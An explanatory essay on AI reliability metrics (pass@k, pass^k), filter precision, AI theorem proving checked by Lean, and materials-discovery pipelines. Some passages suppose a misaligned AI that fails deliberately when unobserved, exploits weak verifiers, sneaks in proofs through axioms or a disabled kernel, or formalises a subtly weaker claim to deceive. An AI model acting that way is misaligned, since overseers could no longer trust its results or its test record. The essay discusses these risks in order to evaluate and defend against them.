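# AI tasks that tolerate occasional failure and AI tasks that need consistency

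## One success out of many, or success every time

Some uses of AI can tolerate more failure than others. In a *search-and-filter use*, an AI makes many attempts at something, a check rejects the bad ones, and people use only what passes. In a *high-repetition use*, an AI handles many instances of a job, and each output takes effect without a second try. A family that asks a chatbot for forty names for a new dog is using it to search and filter. They need only one good name, and reading thirty-nine bad ones takes a minute. An airline that lets a chatbot change passengers' bookings has a high-repetition use. If the chatbot cancels a passenger's ticket by mistake, the thousands of bookings it changed correctly don't help that passenger.

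The *filter* is whatever selects the attempts to keep. In the dog example, it is the family's taste. In technical work, it may be a program that checks mathematical proofs, a physical simulation, software tests or a human reviewer.

The distinction affects how one could show that an AI system is safe to use. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a specified setting. The same model may therefore have a sound safety case for suggesting ideas that a strict filter then checks, but not for issuing refunds on its own.

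### Two ways to count success

The measure for search-and-filter uses comes from research on programs that write programs. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that translated pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in plain English, into C++. The system tried translations until one passed the supplied test cases or it reached its limit on trials. The main score was the share of problems solved within a given number of trials. It rose from about 25% with only the most likely translation to 44.7% with 100 trials. A program counted only if it also passed hidden tests not used in the search.

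Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took over this idea under the name *pass@k*: the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. They were testing Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing Python, on 164 hand-written problems with automatic tests. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1−p)^k, and so

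$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

The opposite measure came three years later. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, had AI agents (models that act by calling software tools) serve simulated shoppers and air travellers. They argued that pass@k suits the *discovery* of solutions where good verification exists, and that work such as customer service needs "reliability and consistency" instead. For that they defined *pass^k*, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. With independent attempts,

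$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k.$$

The chance of at least one success in k attempts and the chance of success on all k are equal at k = 1, but they diverge quickly as k grows. Chen and colleagues printed three sample problems on which a single Codex attempt passed the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On the middle one, which asks for the sum of the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, ten attempts give an 84.5% chance of at least one success. On the hardest, a hundred attempts give about a 39% chance. The easiest problem, adding one to every element of a list, has only a 35% chance of being solved on all ten of ten attempts.

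The two measures can also favor different settings. A language model's "temperature" controls how varied its outputs are. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 when the model had one attempt and 0.8 when it had a hundred. Variety helps when one success is enough, but it is of little use to a company that wants the same correct answer for every customer.

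### Two agents with the same average

Most published scores are averages over tasks, and an average can hide whether an agent is better suited to work that needs one success out of many attempts or work that needs success every time. For example, Agent A and Agent B could both succeed 70% of the time overall if A has a 70% chance on every task, while B always succeeds on 70% of the tasks and never on the rest.

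| | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 97.3% | 34.3% |
| Agent B | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Behind a good filter, A is much the better agent, since three tries solve nearly everything. B gains nothing from extra tries. Where every output takes effect, B has the advantage, and an operator who learns which tasks it cannot do may send those to a person. (An operator who never learns this will fail the same customers every time.)

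In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also argue that accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. Their outcome-consistency score measures this difference by averaging (2p−1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 0 if the agent succeeds half the time, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. Agent A gets 0.16. Agent B gets 1 even though it fails three tasks in ten, because the score is designed to leave accuracy to other measures.

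A and B are the two extremes. For any agent with average success rate a, pass^k is between a^k and a, and pass@k is between a and 1−(1−a)^k. The more the agent's success rate varies from task to task, the closer both figures are to a.

Real agents fall in between. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 ten times on each task in a set of ordinary desktop jobs. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on about 36%. It therefore failed every run on about 22%, and its results varied between runs on the remaining 42%. Its average success rate over three runs was about 58%. For an agent of type A, that average would imply a pass@10 of practically 100% and a pass^10 of 0.4%. Putting a benchmark average into the formulas will therefore overestimate the chance of succeeding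 at least once and underestimate the chance of succeeding every time.

Estimating the two measures for a single task needs some care as well. Suppose an agent tries a task ten times and succeeds seven times. Putting 0.7 into the formulas gives 97.3% and 34.3% again, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased for pass@k, because the observed 0.7 is itself partly luck and the formula is curved. The same holds for pass^k. The unbiased method counts the ways of drawing k runs from the n recorded ones, c of which succeeded:

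$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For seven successes in ten and k = 3, these come to 99.2% and 29.2%. A benchmark then averages the results over its tasks.

Pass^k also only approximates what an airline or a shop cares about. It measures repeated attempts at the same task, but a deployed agent handles thousands of different tasks, and no operator expects it to go a month without a mistake. At 99.9% success per case, an agent still fails about ten times in 10,000 cases, and whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of those failures.

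### What a filter lets through

Pass@k also assumes that somebody can find the successful attempt, since it counts a success whenever at least one of the k attempts is correct. Chen and colleagues describe the metric as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of k samples. Most of the gain from a hundred samples depended on that oracle. A fine-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each and 77.5% when the tests were used to choose among a hundred. It solved 44.5% when only the model's own probability for each sample was used to choose among the same number.

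Few filters are oracles. Three quantities describe how good one is. Let p be the share of attempts that are good, s the share of good attempts that the filter accepts, and f its *false-pass rate*, the share of bad attempts that it accepts. Out of N attempts, Np are good and Nps of those get through. The other N(1−p) are bad, and N(1−p)f of those get through as well. The *precision* of the filter is the share of accepted items that really are good:

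$$\text{precision} = \frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}.$$

A filter that never rejects a good attempt (s = 1) and wrongly accepts one bad attempt in a hundred (f = 1%) gives the following results for 10,000 attempts.

| Share of attempts that are good | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 90 | 92% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 100 | 1% |

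Every row uses the same filter but a different *base rate*, which is how common the target is before any check. Hard problems have low base rates almost by definition. The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that looks for rare misconduct among many harmless messages.

Precision does not depend on N, because ten times as many attempts produce ten times as many good results and ten times as many bad ones. Only a better generator (higher p) or a better filter (lower f or higher s) raises precision. The filter often needs to improve a great deal. For example, if one attempt in 10,000 is good, 99% precision requires a false-pass rate of about one in a million.

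*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that when a model writes code and an imperfect test suite checks it, resampling can raise accuracy only up to a ceiling, however much computing is used. More attempts don't lower the chance that a wrong program passes the tests. In the paper's experiments, the proportion of wrong programs among the accepted ones grew with the number of attempts, because the model solved the easy tasks within a few attempts and the later ones went to hard tasks, where correct programs are scarce and false passes more likely.

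Mathematics shows a similar gap. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared scores from automatic grading with scores from checking by hand as the number of samples per problem rose. Both scores generally improved, but the automatic score was higher than the hand-checked one at every sample size. False positives were also more frequent on harder benchmarks.

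The problem gets worse when a system builds on its own accepted results. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) model a loop in which an AI generates candidates, a filter accepts some, and the AI trains on those. They calculate the proportion of newly accepted items that are invalid, which is one minus the precision when only new discoveries count as good. As the loop uses up the easy discoveries, new ones become rarer, and a fixed false-pass rate that did little harm at the start begins to let in errors faster than new discoveries. They call this the contamination trap. Avoiding it requires the filter to become stricter roughly as fast as new discoveries become rarer, unless invalid candidates become rarer too. Retraining can make matters worse, because an error that the filter accepts once may become more likely to reappear. The model is theoretical and greatly simplifies training,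 but the effect of rarer discoveries follows from the precision formula alone. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how this happens in practice when a theorem-proving system scales up generation behind a weak verifier, and false lemmas pile up in its store of facts "like a denial-of-service attack".

Stroebl and colleagues regard wrongly rejecting good attempts as a smaller problem than letting errors through, since one can generate more attempts. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) treats these rejections as more serious, because valid solutions to hard problems are rare and throwing one away may lose an important discovery. Its goal is a filter that rejects as many bad candidates as possible while keeping the loss of good ones under a set limit. Both positions seem right, but under different conditions. If attempts take little compute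 and one in a hundred is good, a filter that discards half the good ones only doubles the number of attempts needed for the same number of finds. If a good attempt turns up once in a month of computing, the same filter may discard the only one.

### Errors by chance and errors by choice

In all these formulas, each attempt is a random draw with a fixed chance of being good, and the filter misses a fixed share of the bad attempts. Neither rate depends on whether someone is watching or how high the stakes are.

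Errors made by chance fit this picture fairly well. An agent may misread a date, or a program may fail to handle an empty list, without anything in the system aiming at that result. Such errors can happen even when no randomness is deliberately added. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness from how three models choose their words, two became more consistent and one became less so, but all three still failed on repeats of tasks they could do. Vague instructions caused some of the failures. Rewriting the tasks to spell out what counted as success raised the GPT-5 agent's rate of three successes in a row from 45% to 58%.

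A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could also make errors on purpose. The urn is then a poor model, because such a system might do well on every test and badly in the one situation where failure serves its aim, which leaves no single p to measure. Its failures also need not be independent, since a thousand copies of a model share the same weights and fail together if the same situation triggers the same choice in all of them. Researchers call these *correlated failures*. They can also come from a shared blind spot, but a misaligned system can choose when they happen. The measured false-pass rate may be too low as well, because a filter that catches 99% of accidental errors may catch far fewer errors made to get past it.

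If an agent handles 1,000 test cases without a failure, and its errors occur at random and at the same rate in testing and in use, we can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%. But if the agent can tell tests from real use and chooses when to make errors, the same record puts no limit on how often it will fail in real use.

Rabanser and colleagues study natural variation and incidental faults, but not deliberate attacks or value alignment. They warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent". A high pass^k is evidence only against errors caused by natural variation and incidental faults.

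A model can also learn to get wrong answers past a verifier without intending to deceive. Stroebl and colleagues point out that models trained on feedback from imperfect verifiers may learn to exploit the verifiers' weaknesses instead of solving the task. Such a model's errors cluster among the kinds the verifier misses, so a false-pass rate measured on an earlier model's mistakes would be too low for it.

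### Where others have drawn the line

"Search-and-filter" and "high-repetition" are working labels. The literature has no established classification of this kind, and writers who make a similar distinction have divided tasks differently.

The AI company Anthropic bases the choice of measure on product requirements. Its *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success matters and pass^k for agents where consistency is essential. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends both measures for the same agent, without distinguishing between uses, with pass@k as an optimistic bound and pass^k as a pessimistic one. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng et al., 2026) also uses both on a single set of industrial data-analysis tasks.

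In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, the engineer Marc Brooker accepts pass@k only where tasks are simple, evaluators are reliable and no humans are in the loop. The objection is that the chance of failing every attempt shrinks exponentially as k grows. A twenty-sided die that has to show one particular number succeeds 5% of the time, yet its pass@100 is 99.4%. People who use agents are less tolerant of failure and usually need several steps in a row to work, so pass^k is the better guide.

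Rabanser and colleagues, who found that two years of rising accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability, instead divide uses by how autonomously the AI acts. When AI assists a person, as a coding assistant does, the person reviews its output before it takes effect, but when AI acts alone, as in an unattended workflow, its output takes effect without that review. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

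The two accounts disagree less about the role of people than they seem to, because they have different jobs in mind for the human. Brooker wants humans out of the loop before repeated failure becomes tolerable, and the user in that account sits through nine failures to get one success. Rabanser and colleagues find failure more tolerable with a human in the loop, but their programmer only has to look at a suggestion and decline it, which takes little effort as long as bad suggestions are few and easy to recognise. A person can therefore act as a filter, but a slow and expensive one, and the arithmetic of precision applies to people as much as to test suites. If ninety-nine of every hundred candidates that reach an expert are wrong, the expert's time limits the whole search.

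Both accounts consider more than the number of attempts. Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still average well. Averages are a fair summary only in what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions matters much. An airline chatbot that occasionally books the wrong seat may be close to that setting, but one that can delete the reservations database is not, even if its success rate is the same.

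## Theorem proving with a proof checker

A mathematician who wants to settle a conjecture needs only one correct proof. Wrong proofs waste little more than computing time, as long as something reliably tells them apart from correct ones. A *proof checker* is a program that does this. Most of the AI systems described below use one called Lean. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct.

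### How Lean accepts or rejects a proof

A small theorem in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) is useful for showing the steps. It states that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. In Lean, the statement could read as follows.

```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1
```

The first bracket declares that x is a real number, the second gives the name h to the assumption that x is at least −1, and the conclusion follows the last colon. Symbols such as ℝ and ≤ refer to definitions in Mathlib, a community library of formalised mathematics.

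A person or an AI then has to prove the conclusion from the assumption, usually with *tactics*, which are commands such as "rewrite this expression" or "argue by induction". After each tactic, Lean shows what is left to prove. Three steps are enough here. The square (x−1)² cannot be negative, x+1 cannot be negative because of h, and their product expands to the polynomial in the statement.

Tactics are programs and may contain bugs, so Lean does not rely on them to be correct. Tactics produce a *proof term*, a record of every inference, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that record against the rules of logic. The kernel accepts the proof if every inference is valid and the record ends in exactly the stated conclusion. A single invalid inference makes it reject the whole proof. A proof that used (x−1)(x+1)² instead would fail, because that multiplies out to x³ + x² − x − 1.

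A submitter can also try to get around the kernel. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists several ways: a submission can assume the desired result as an axiom, redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, prove a statement that only resembles the target, or switch the kernel off. The paper therefore uses Comparator, a stricter checker from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator starts from a trusted copy of the statement and compiles the submission in isolation. It accepts the submission only if the statement and all the definitions behind it match the trusted copy, the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and the proof passes a fresh run of the kernel.

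The proof checker is designed to reject invalid inferences, whether a model makes them by mistake or on purpose, so its false-pass rate should stay close to zero even for a model that is trying to cheat.

According to *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), when a checker accepts a proof, that establishes that the formal statement follows from the declared axioms and definitions. It does not establish that the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant, that the result is new or that it matters. Rejection establishes even less. The checker accepts almost no invalid proofs, but some correct arguments never pass it. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a model may find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, for instance because the argument uses standard results that Mathlib lacks.

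### How many attempts survive

People who announce AI proofs seldom say how many attempts failed. Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Their benchmark, from September 2026, supplies the denominator. Bloom runs a website that collects questions posed by the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős. From 652 open problems there, he chose those that seemed hardest and most interesting, which gave 68 formal conjectures.

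Five AI models had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. A solution counted only if Comparator accepted a proof of the conjecture or of its negation. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models solved none. At Astra's rate, a solution costs about $10,000 including failed attempts, though nobody had to read the failed attempts.

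Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, which brought the total to five conjectures and the computing bill to over $220,000. One of the five, which dates from 1931, is that if all the subsets of a set of n whole numbers up to N have different sums, then N must be at least some fixed multiple of 2ⁿ. Astra proved this conjecture false.

The chance of success varied widely between conjectures. Astra succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at the five it solved, including all six attempts at one and all four at another. It failed in all 172 of its attempts at 56 of the others. Extra attempts helped with two conjectures, each of which Astra solved only once in three attempts. For most of the list, though, a few more attempts at these budgets would probably not have helped.

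A success rate is harder to calculate from OpenAI's own announcements. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection" of ten results on long-standing open problems. An internal model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, but did not make clear whether this was for each problem or for all ten. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reads it as less than $2,000 for each, and points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. The number of failures doesn't affect whether the ten proofs are correct, but it greatly affects how much the next one will cost. At $2,000 an attempt, solving ten out of 20 problems would cost $4,000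 per success, and solving ten out of 1,000 would cost $200,000 per success.

According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, drawn from about 4,000 attempted problems. That is about one family for every eleven problems, but about half of the release was unverified. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen. The kernel rejects a proof that a sign error breaks, but a human reader can easily miss the error.

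On the same day, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture together with a Lean version, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation methods is NP-hard, which computer scientists take to mean that no efficient algorithm can do it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 relies on the checker even more heavily. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* recounts that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with the company's model Claude, released the proof as a Lean formalisation of about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note instead of a conventional paper. Reading the formalisation at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Anyone who wants to check the proof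 can instead run Lean on it and read only the final statement and the definitions behind it.

### When people are the filter

If a proof has no formal version, somebody has to read it. First Proof, a project that tests AI on problems from mathematicians' own unpublished research, shows how much work this takes. OpenAI tried all ten problems in the first round, in February 2026, with an internal model. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Expert reviewers judged about five of the solutions correct. For six problems, a majority of assessors accepted the solution from Google DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia.

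For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and recruited thirty referees for the 39 submissions. Each submission went to two or three referees, so the round needed between 78 and 117 reports. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The referees also judged novelty, exposition and citations, which Lean cannot judge, and they could ask for revisions where Lean would have rejected the proof. But as Adamczewski and Bloom note, people have to repeat this work for every new system.

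In a larger study, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia on 700 conjectures that Bloom's website listed as open. Aletheia's verifier, which reads proofs written in ordinary language, did the first round of filtering, and mathematicians then graded what it had passed.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Conjectures tried | 700 |
| Answers that the AI verifier passed | 212 |
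| Answers clear enough to grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Answered the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

Of the nine answers that were correct but not new, five pointed to a solution already in the literature, and four were rediscoveries of solutions that people later found in print. Two of the four new answers settled only part of a problem, and the team's experts thought that none of the four would make a research paper by itself. Thirteen out of 700 may understate the success rate, because the graders looked only at answers the AI verifier had passed and did not count any good ones among the 488 it had not passed.

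The AI verifier's precision was therefore 31.5% if any correct argument counts, 6.5% if the argument must answer the intended question, and 2% if that answer must also be new.

Suppose a referee reads those 200 answers, accepts every correct argument and catches nine out of ten flawed ones. The referee would pass all 63 correct arguments and about 14 flawed ones, for a precision of 82%. If only one answer in a hundred were correct, the same referee would pass about ten flawed arguments for every correct one, for a precision of 9%. A proof checker would keep the precision near 100% in both cases.

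Human referees also disagree. Aletheia's original answer to one problem relied at an important point on "standard comparison theorems". Of the five mathematicians who graded it, four found this acceptable and one found it too loose. They could not resolve the disagreement by discussing it, so Feng and colleagues published the answer from a different run.

*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines an AI that writes 100 papers a day, only one of which contains an error. A mathematician who doesn't know which paper is wrong has to check all 100. The essay concludes that any error rate above zero, even one in 100,000, makes such a tool unusable. This seems too strong, because mathematicians already work with a literature that contains mistakes. But a reader who needs to be certain of a particular theorem still has to check its proof, however accurate the tool is on average.

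AI could do some of the checking. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports tests of OSVerify, a tool the paper's author helped develop, on solutions to First Proof problems. OSVerify, using a deliberately weak model, caught 58% of the invalid solutions when allowed to reject at most 5% of the valid ones. A majority vote over sixteen checks by the same model caught 36%.

Stronger models also miss errors. Three AI systems checked an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, over twelve rounds and found no errors. OSVerify then found one. If each round had had an independent 50% chance of catching it, all twelve would have missed it only about once in 4,000 cases. The rounds' failures were probably correlated, so a thirteenth round of the same kind would have added little.

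### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

With a proof checker, people don't need to read a proof to know that it is correct, but they still need to read the statement. For FrontierMath Erdős, 50 of the 68 formal statements came from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), an open library of formalised problems that Google DeepMind maintains. An AI pipeline translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each translation. Reading 68 statements is far less work than refereeing 68 proofs, but if the reader misses a mistake in a statement, the proof checker won't detect it.

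Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier case in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and their variants, and obtained checked resolutions of nine. The nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. Part of another, number 741, depends on what "density" means for a set of whole numbers. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under a second, but the claim remains open under a third.

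Some statements are unsuitable before anyone translates them into Lean. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, left out a published version of Vaught's conjecture, which says that the number of different countable structures satisfying a given set of axioms is either countable or equal to the number of real numbers. The published version was only about the size of this number, so it followed trivially from the continuum hypothesis, which says that no size lies between those two. In the study by Feng and colleagues, Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as the website stated it, but the website had accurately copied the problem from a paper in which Erdős had misstated it.

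Such mistakes are likely to be overrepresented among solved problems. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark built on conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, assumes that some of its formal statements are wrong and that the wrong ones are easier to resolve. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 formal statements are wrong, and that an AI resolves half of the wrong ones but only 1% of the right ones. It then produces about ten proofs for wrong statements and ten for right ones. All the proofs are valid, but about half resolve a statement that differs from the intended conjecture, even though 98% of the formal statements were right.

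How often this happens varies. In the study by Feng and colleagues, 50 of the 63 technically correct answers missed the intended question, mostly because Aletheia did not know the website's conventions for technical terms. But when people reviewed all 44 conjectures from the number-sequence encyclopedia that an earlier system had resolved, they found no wrong formalisation. As a precaution, *Formal Conjectures* also formalises easier, already solved versions of a problem. If somebody disproves a version that mathematicians know to be true, one of the definitions is probably wrong.

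A misaligned model would also have more room to deceive in the statement than in the proof. If the same model writes both, it could formalise a slightly weaker claim that looks right and then give a valid proof of it. Comparator guards against a substituted statement only if someone other than the model wrote the trusted copy or a person has read that copy carefully.

A formal proof can also be correct when the written argument it accompanies is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a proof of the polynomial theorem that used the incorrect factorisation (x−1)(x+1)², and asked for a Lean version. The model used the correct factorisation instead, so Lean accepted a different proof from the one they had supplied.

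Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow with an external force can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and uses a different calculation. They accept that the Lean code establishes the final theorem, but argue that the paper still needs ordinary peer review because Lean has checked a different argument.

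They also show theoretically that, in general, resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, however, and a mathematician can still check one short statement by reading it.

### Flaws in the checking software

The weak points in Lean that Adamczewski and Bloom describe are in the parts around the kernel. For example, Lean has a shortcut for long calculations that runs compiled code and accepts the answer without checking it. A user can replace that code to make Lean accept a false result. Comparator rejects every proof that uses the shortcut, because the shortcut adds an axiom. A faulty tactic can also produce an invalid proof term, but the fresh run of the kernel catches it.

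None of the attacks on their list exploits an error in the kernel's logic. But users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment in which Comparator runs, and a bug in any of them could affect many proofs at once. A system that makes millions of attempts against the same checker is quite likely to come across any such bug, and training that rewards accepted proofs would then reinforce its use. The damage would be easier to undo than in most other uses of AI, because users can recheck every stored proof once the bug is fixed.

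### More correct results than people can absorb

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined almost 33,000 mathematics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between March and August 2026. The share that disclosed using AI rose from 4.75% in March to 24.14% in August. Papers in which AI had contributed to the mathematics itself reported full solutions to 510 named open problems. That count is based on the papers' own descriptions, which nobody has checked independently.

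Lean can confirm that a proof is correct long before anyone understands it. Adamczewski and Bloom write that mathematicians have not yet properly "digested" Astra's five proofs. Bloom found the argument for the 1931 problem more natural in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and wrote an informal explanation for the website. Human experts still have to write the full papers.

The slowest step for Feng and colleagues was checking whether an answer addressed the intended problem and whether it had already been published. They stress that formal verification cannot help with either question. Their count of new solutions fell from nine to four as they and outside experts searched the literature further. Even a perfect check of the reasoning would have passed all 63 technically correct answers, and people would still have had to find the four new ones.

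## Materials discovery

A company that wants a better battery electrolyte needs only one material that works, so materials discovery is also a search-and-filter use. But chemistry has nothing as reliable as a proof checker, so candidates go through a series of imperfect filters. A model proposes a crystal, a calculation estimates whether it is stable, chemists or robots try to make it, an instrument identifies what they made, and further measurements show whether it is useful. The later filters are generally slower and more expensive, and they have to catch any errors the earlier ones let through.

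### Computed stability

The first test in most searches is whether a crystal would tend to turn into something else. The usual measure is *energy above the convex hull*. As Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues (2026) explain in *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction*, a material is on the hull if it cannot lower its energy by changing its structure or splitting into other materials. If it can, its energy above the hull is the energy per atom it would release by doing so.

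For example, suppose elements A and B form the compounds A₃B and AB₃, with energies of −0.60 and −0.80 electronvolts (eV) per atom relative to the pure elements. An equal mixture of the two compounds contains as many A atoms as B atoms and has an average energy of −0.70. A proposed crystal AB with an energy of −0.75 would be on the hull. At −0.65, it would be 0.05 eV (50 meV) per atom above the hull and could release that energy by splitting into A₃B and AB₃.

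The energies usually come from *density functional theory* (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation. Even with exact energies, stability would be an imperfect filter, because materials above the hull can last indefinitely, as diamond does even though graphite has lower energy. Schlesinger and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only about half of the materials in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large catalogue of known crystals, are on the hull. A filter that accepted only materials on the hull would therefore reject about half of these known crystals, most of which are within 67 meV per atom of it.

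In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) applied the stability filter on a very large scale. Their system, Google DeepMind's GNoME, generated more than a billion candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network estimated each candidate's energy, DFT checked the most promising ones, and the results became training data for the next round. After six rounds, GNoME had found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with the materials in earlier databases. Only 381,000 of them were on the hull once it included all the new crystals, because these also compete with one another. The new crystals also displaced at least 5,000 materials previously considered stable from the hull. Unlike a valid proof, a stability result can stop holding when somebody finds a competing material with lower energy.

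What Merchant and colleagues call the hit rate is the network's precision, with DFT deciding which candidates are good. It rose from under 6% in the first round to over 80% in the last, compared with 1% in earlier work. The precision formula gives an idea of how much the filter had to improve. Suppose that one candidate in 100 is stable and that the network never rejects a stable one. A precision of 6% then corresponds to a false-pass rate of about 16%, and a precision of 80% to one of about 0.25%:

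$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times 0.0025}\approx 80\%.$$

The network would have to go from accepting one in six bad candidates to accepting one in 400. Its actual improvement may have been smaller, because the candidates may also have improved.

DFT makes errors too. Merchant and colleagues recalculated some of their crystals with r²SCAN, a more accurate version of DFT that takes about five times as long. Under r²SCAN, 84% of the crystals with two or three elements were still stable, as were 86.8% of those with four. Of 100 candidates the network passes, then, roughly 80 are stable under the standard calculation, and roughly 70 of those are also stable under r²SCAN.

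The comparable figure for materials in an existing database, the Materials Project, was 90%. GNoME's lower figure could mean that a search through a billion candidates tends to select materials whose stability the standard calculation overestimates, but the evidence for this is weak. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, compared GNoME's materials with catalogued ones of similar chemistry and found that GNoME's figure was lower in some comparisons and higher in others.

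Aduru also showed that an overall error rate can mislead a laboratory that has to choose a target. The two calculations disagreed on about 13% of the 139,541 GNoME materials with r²SCAN results. They disagreed on 4% of one group of four-element metallic compounds and 31% of a group of four-element oxides containing metals such as iron or nickel. Aduru does not claim to know which calculation is right about any particular material, but a laboratory that works only on such oxides should expect the better calculation to overturn far more than 13% of its targets.

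### Whether anyone can make it

Knowing that a material is stable is little help in working out how to make it. In a furnace, the ingredients may react too slowly, or they may form a different compound first and react no further. Schlesinger and colleagues call synthesis the primary bottleneck in materials discovery.

Several groups have trained models to predict whether a material can be made. The models learn from long lists of successful syntheses, but chemists seldom publish their failures. Developers can measure what share of known materials a model accepts, which is about 80–90% for the four models that Schlesinger and colleagues examined. But without a list of materials that cannot be made, they can't directly measure the false-pass rate, which is the share of such materials that a model wrongly accepts.

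Schlesinger and colleagues used thermodynamics in place of the missing data on failed reactions. They looked at a material's energy above the hull and at how strongly a recipe's ingredients favour the target over competing products. The second measure was below 100 meV per atom in 92% of 2,495 successful reactions from the literature. They then generated 2,673 hypothetical oxides. About 60% were more than 100 meV above the hull, and about 60% of the rest had no recipe below the limit for the second measure, so roughly 420 (16%) met both criteria. The four models tended to score the less plausible materials lower, but still accepted too many of them.

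Precision depends heavily on the false-pass rate, which is unknown. Suppose 16% of candidates can be made and a model accepts 85% of those. Its precision is 62% if it also accepts 10% of the others, but only 24% if it accepts half of them. The model would get the same score in both cases on a test that uses only known materials.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley. Software proposes up to five recipes for each target material by analogy with published ones. Robots mix the powders, heat them for four hours and scan the product with X-rays. If less than half of the product appears to be the target, another program identifies which intermediate compounds hindered the reaction and suggests a new recipe.

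| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Candidates that seemed stable and had no record in the sources checked | 432 |
| Stable in air, according to calculations | 146 |
| Ingredients readily available | 57 |
| Target found in the product | 36 |

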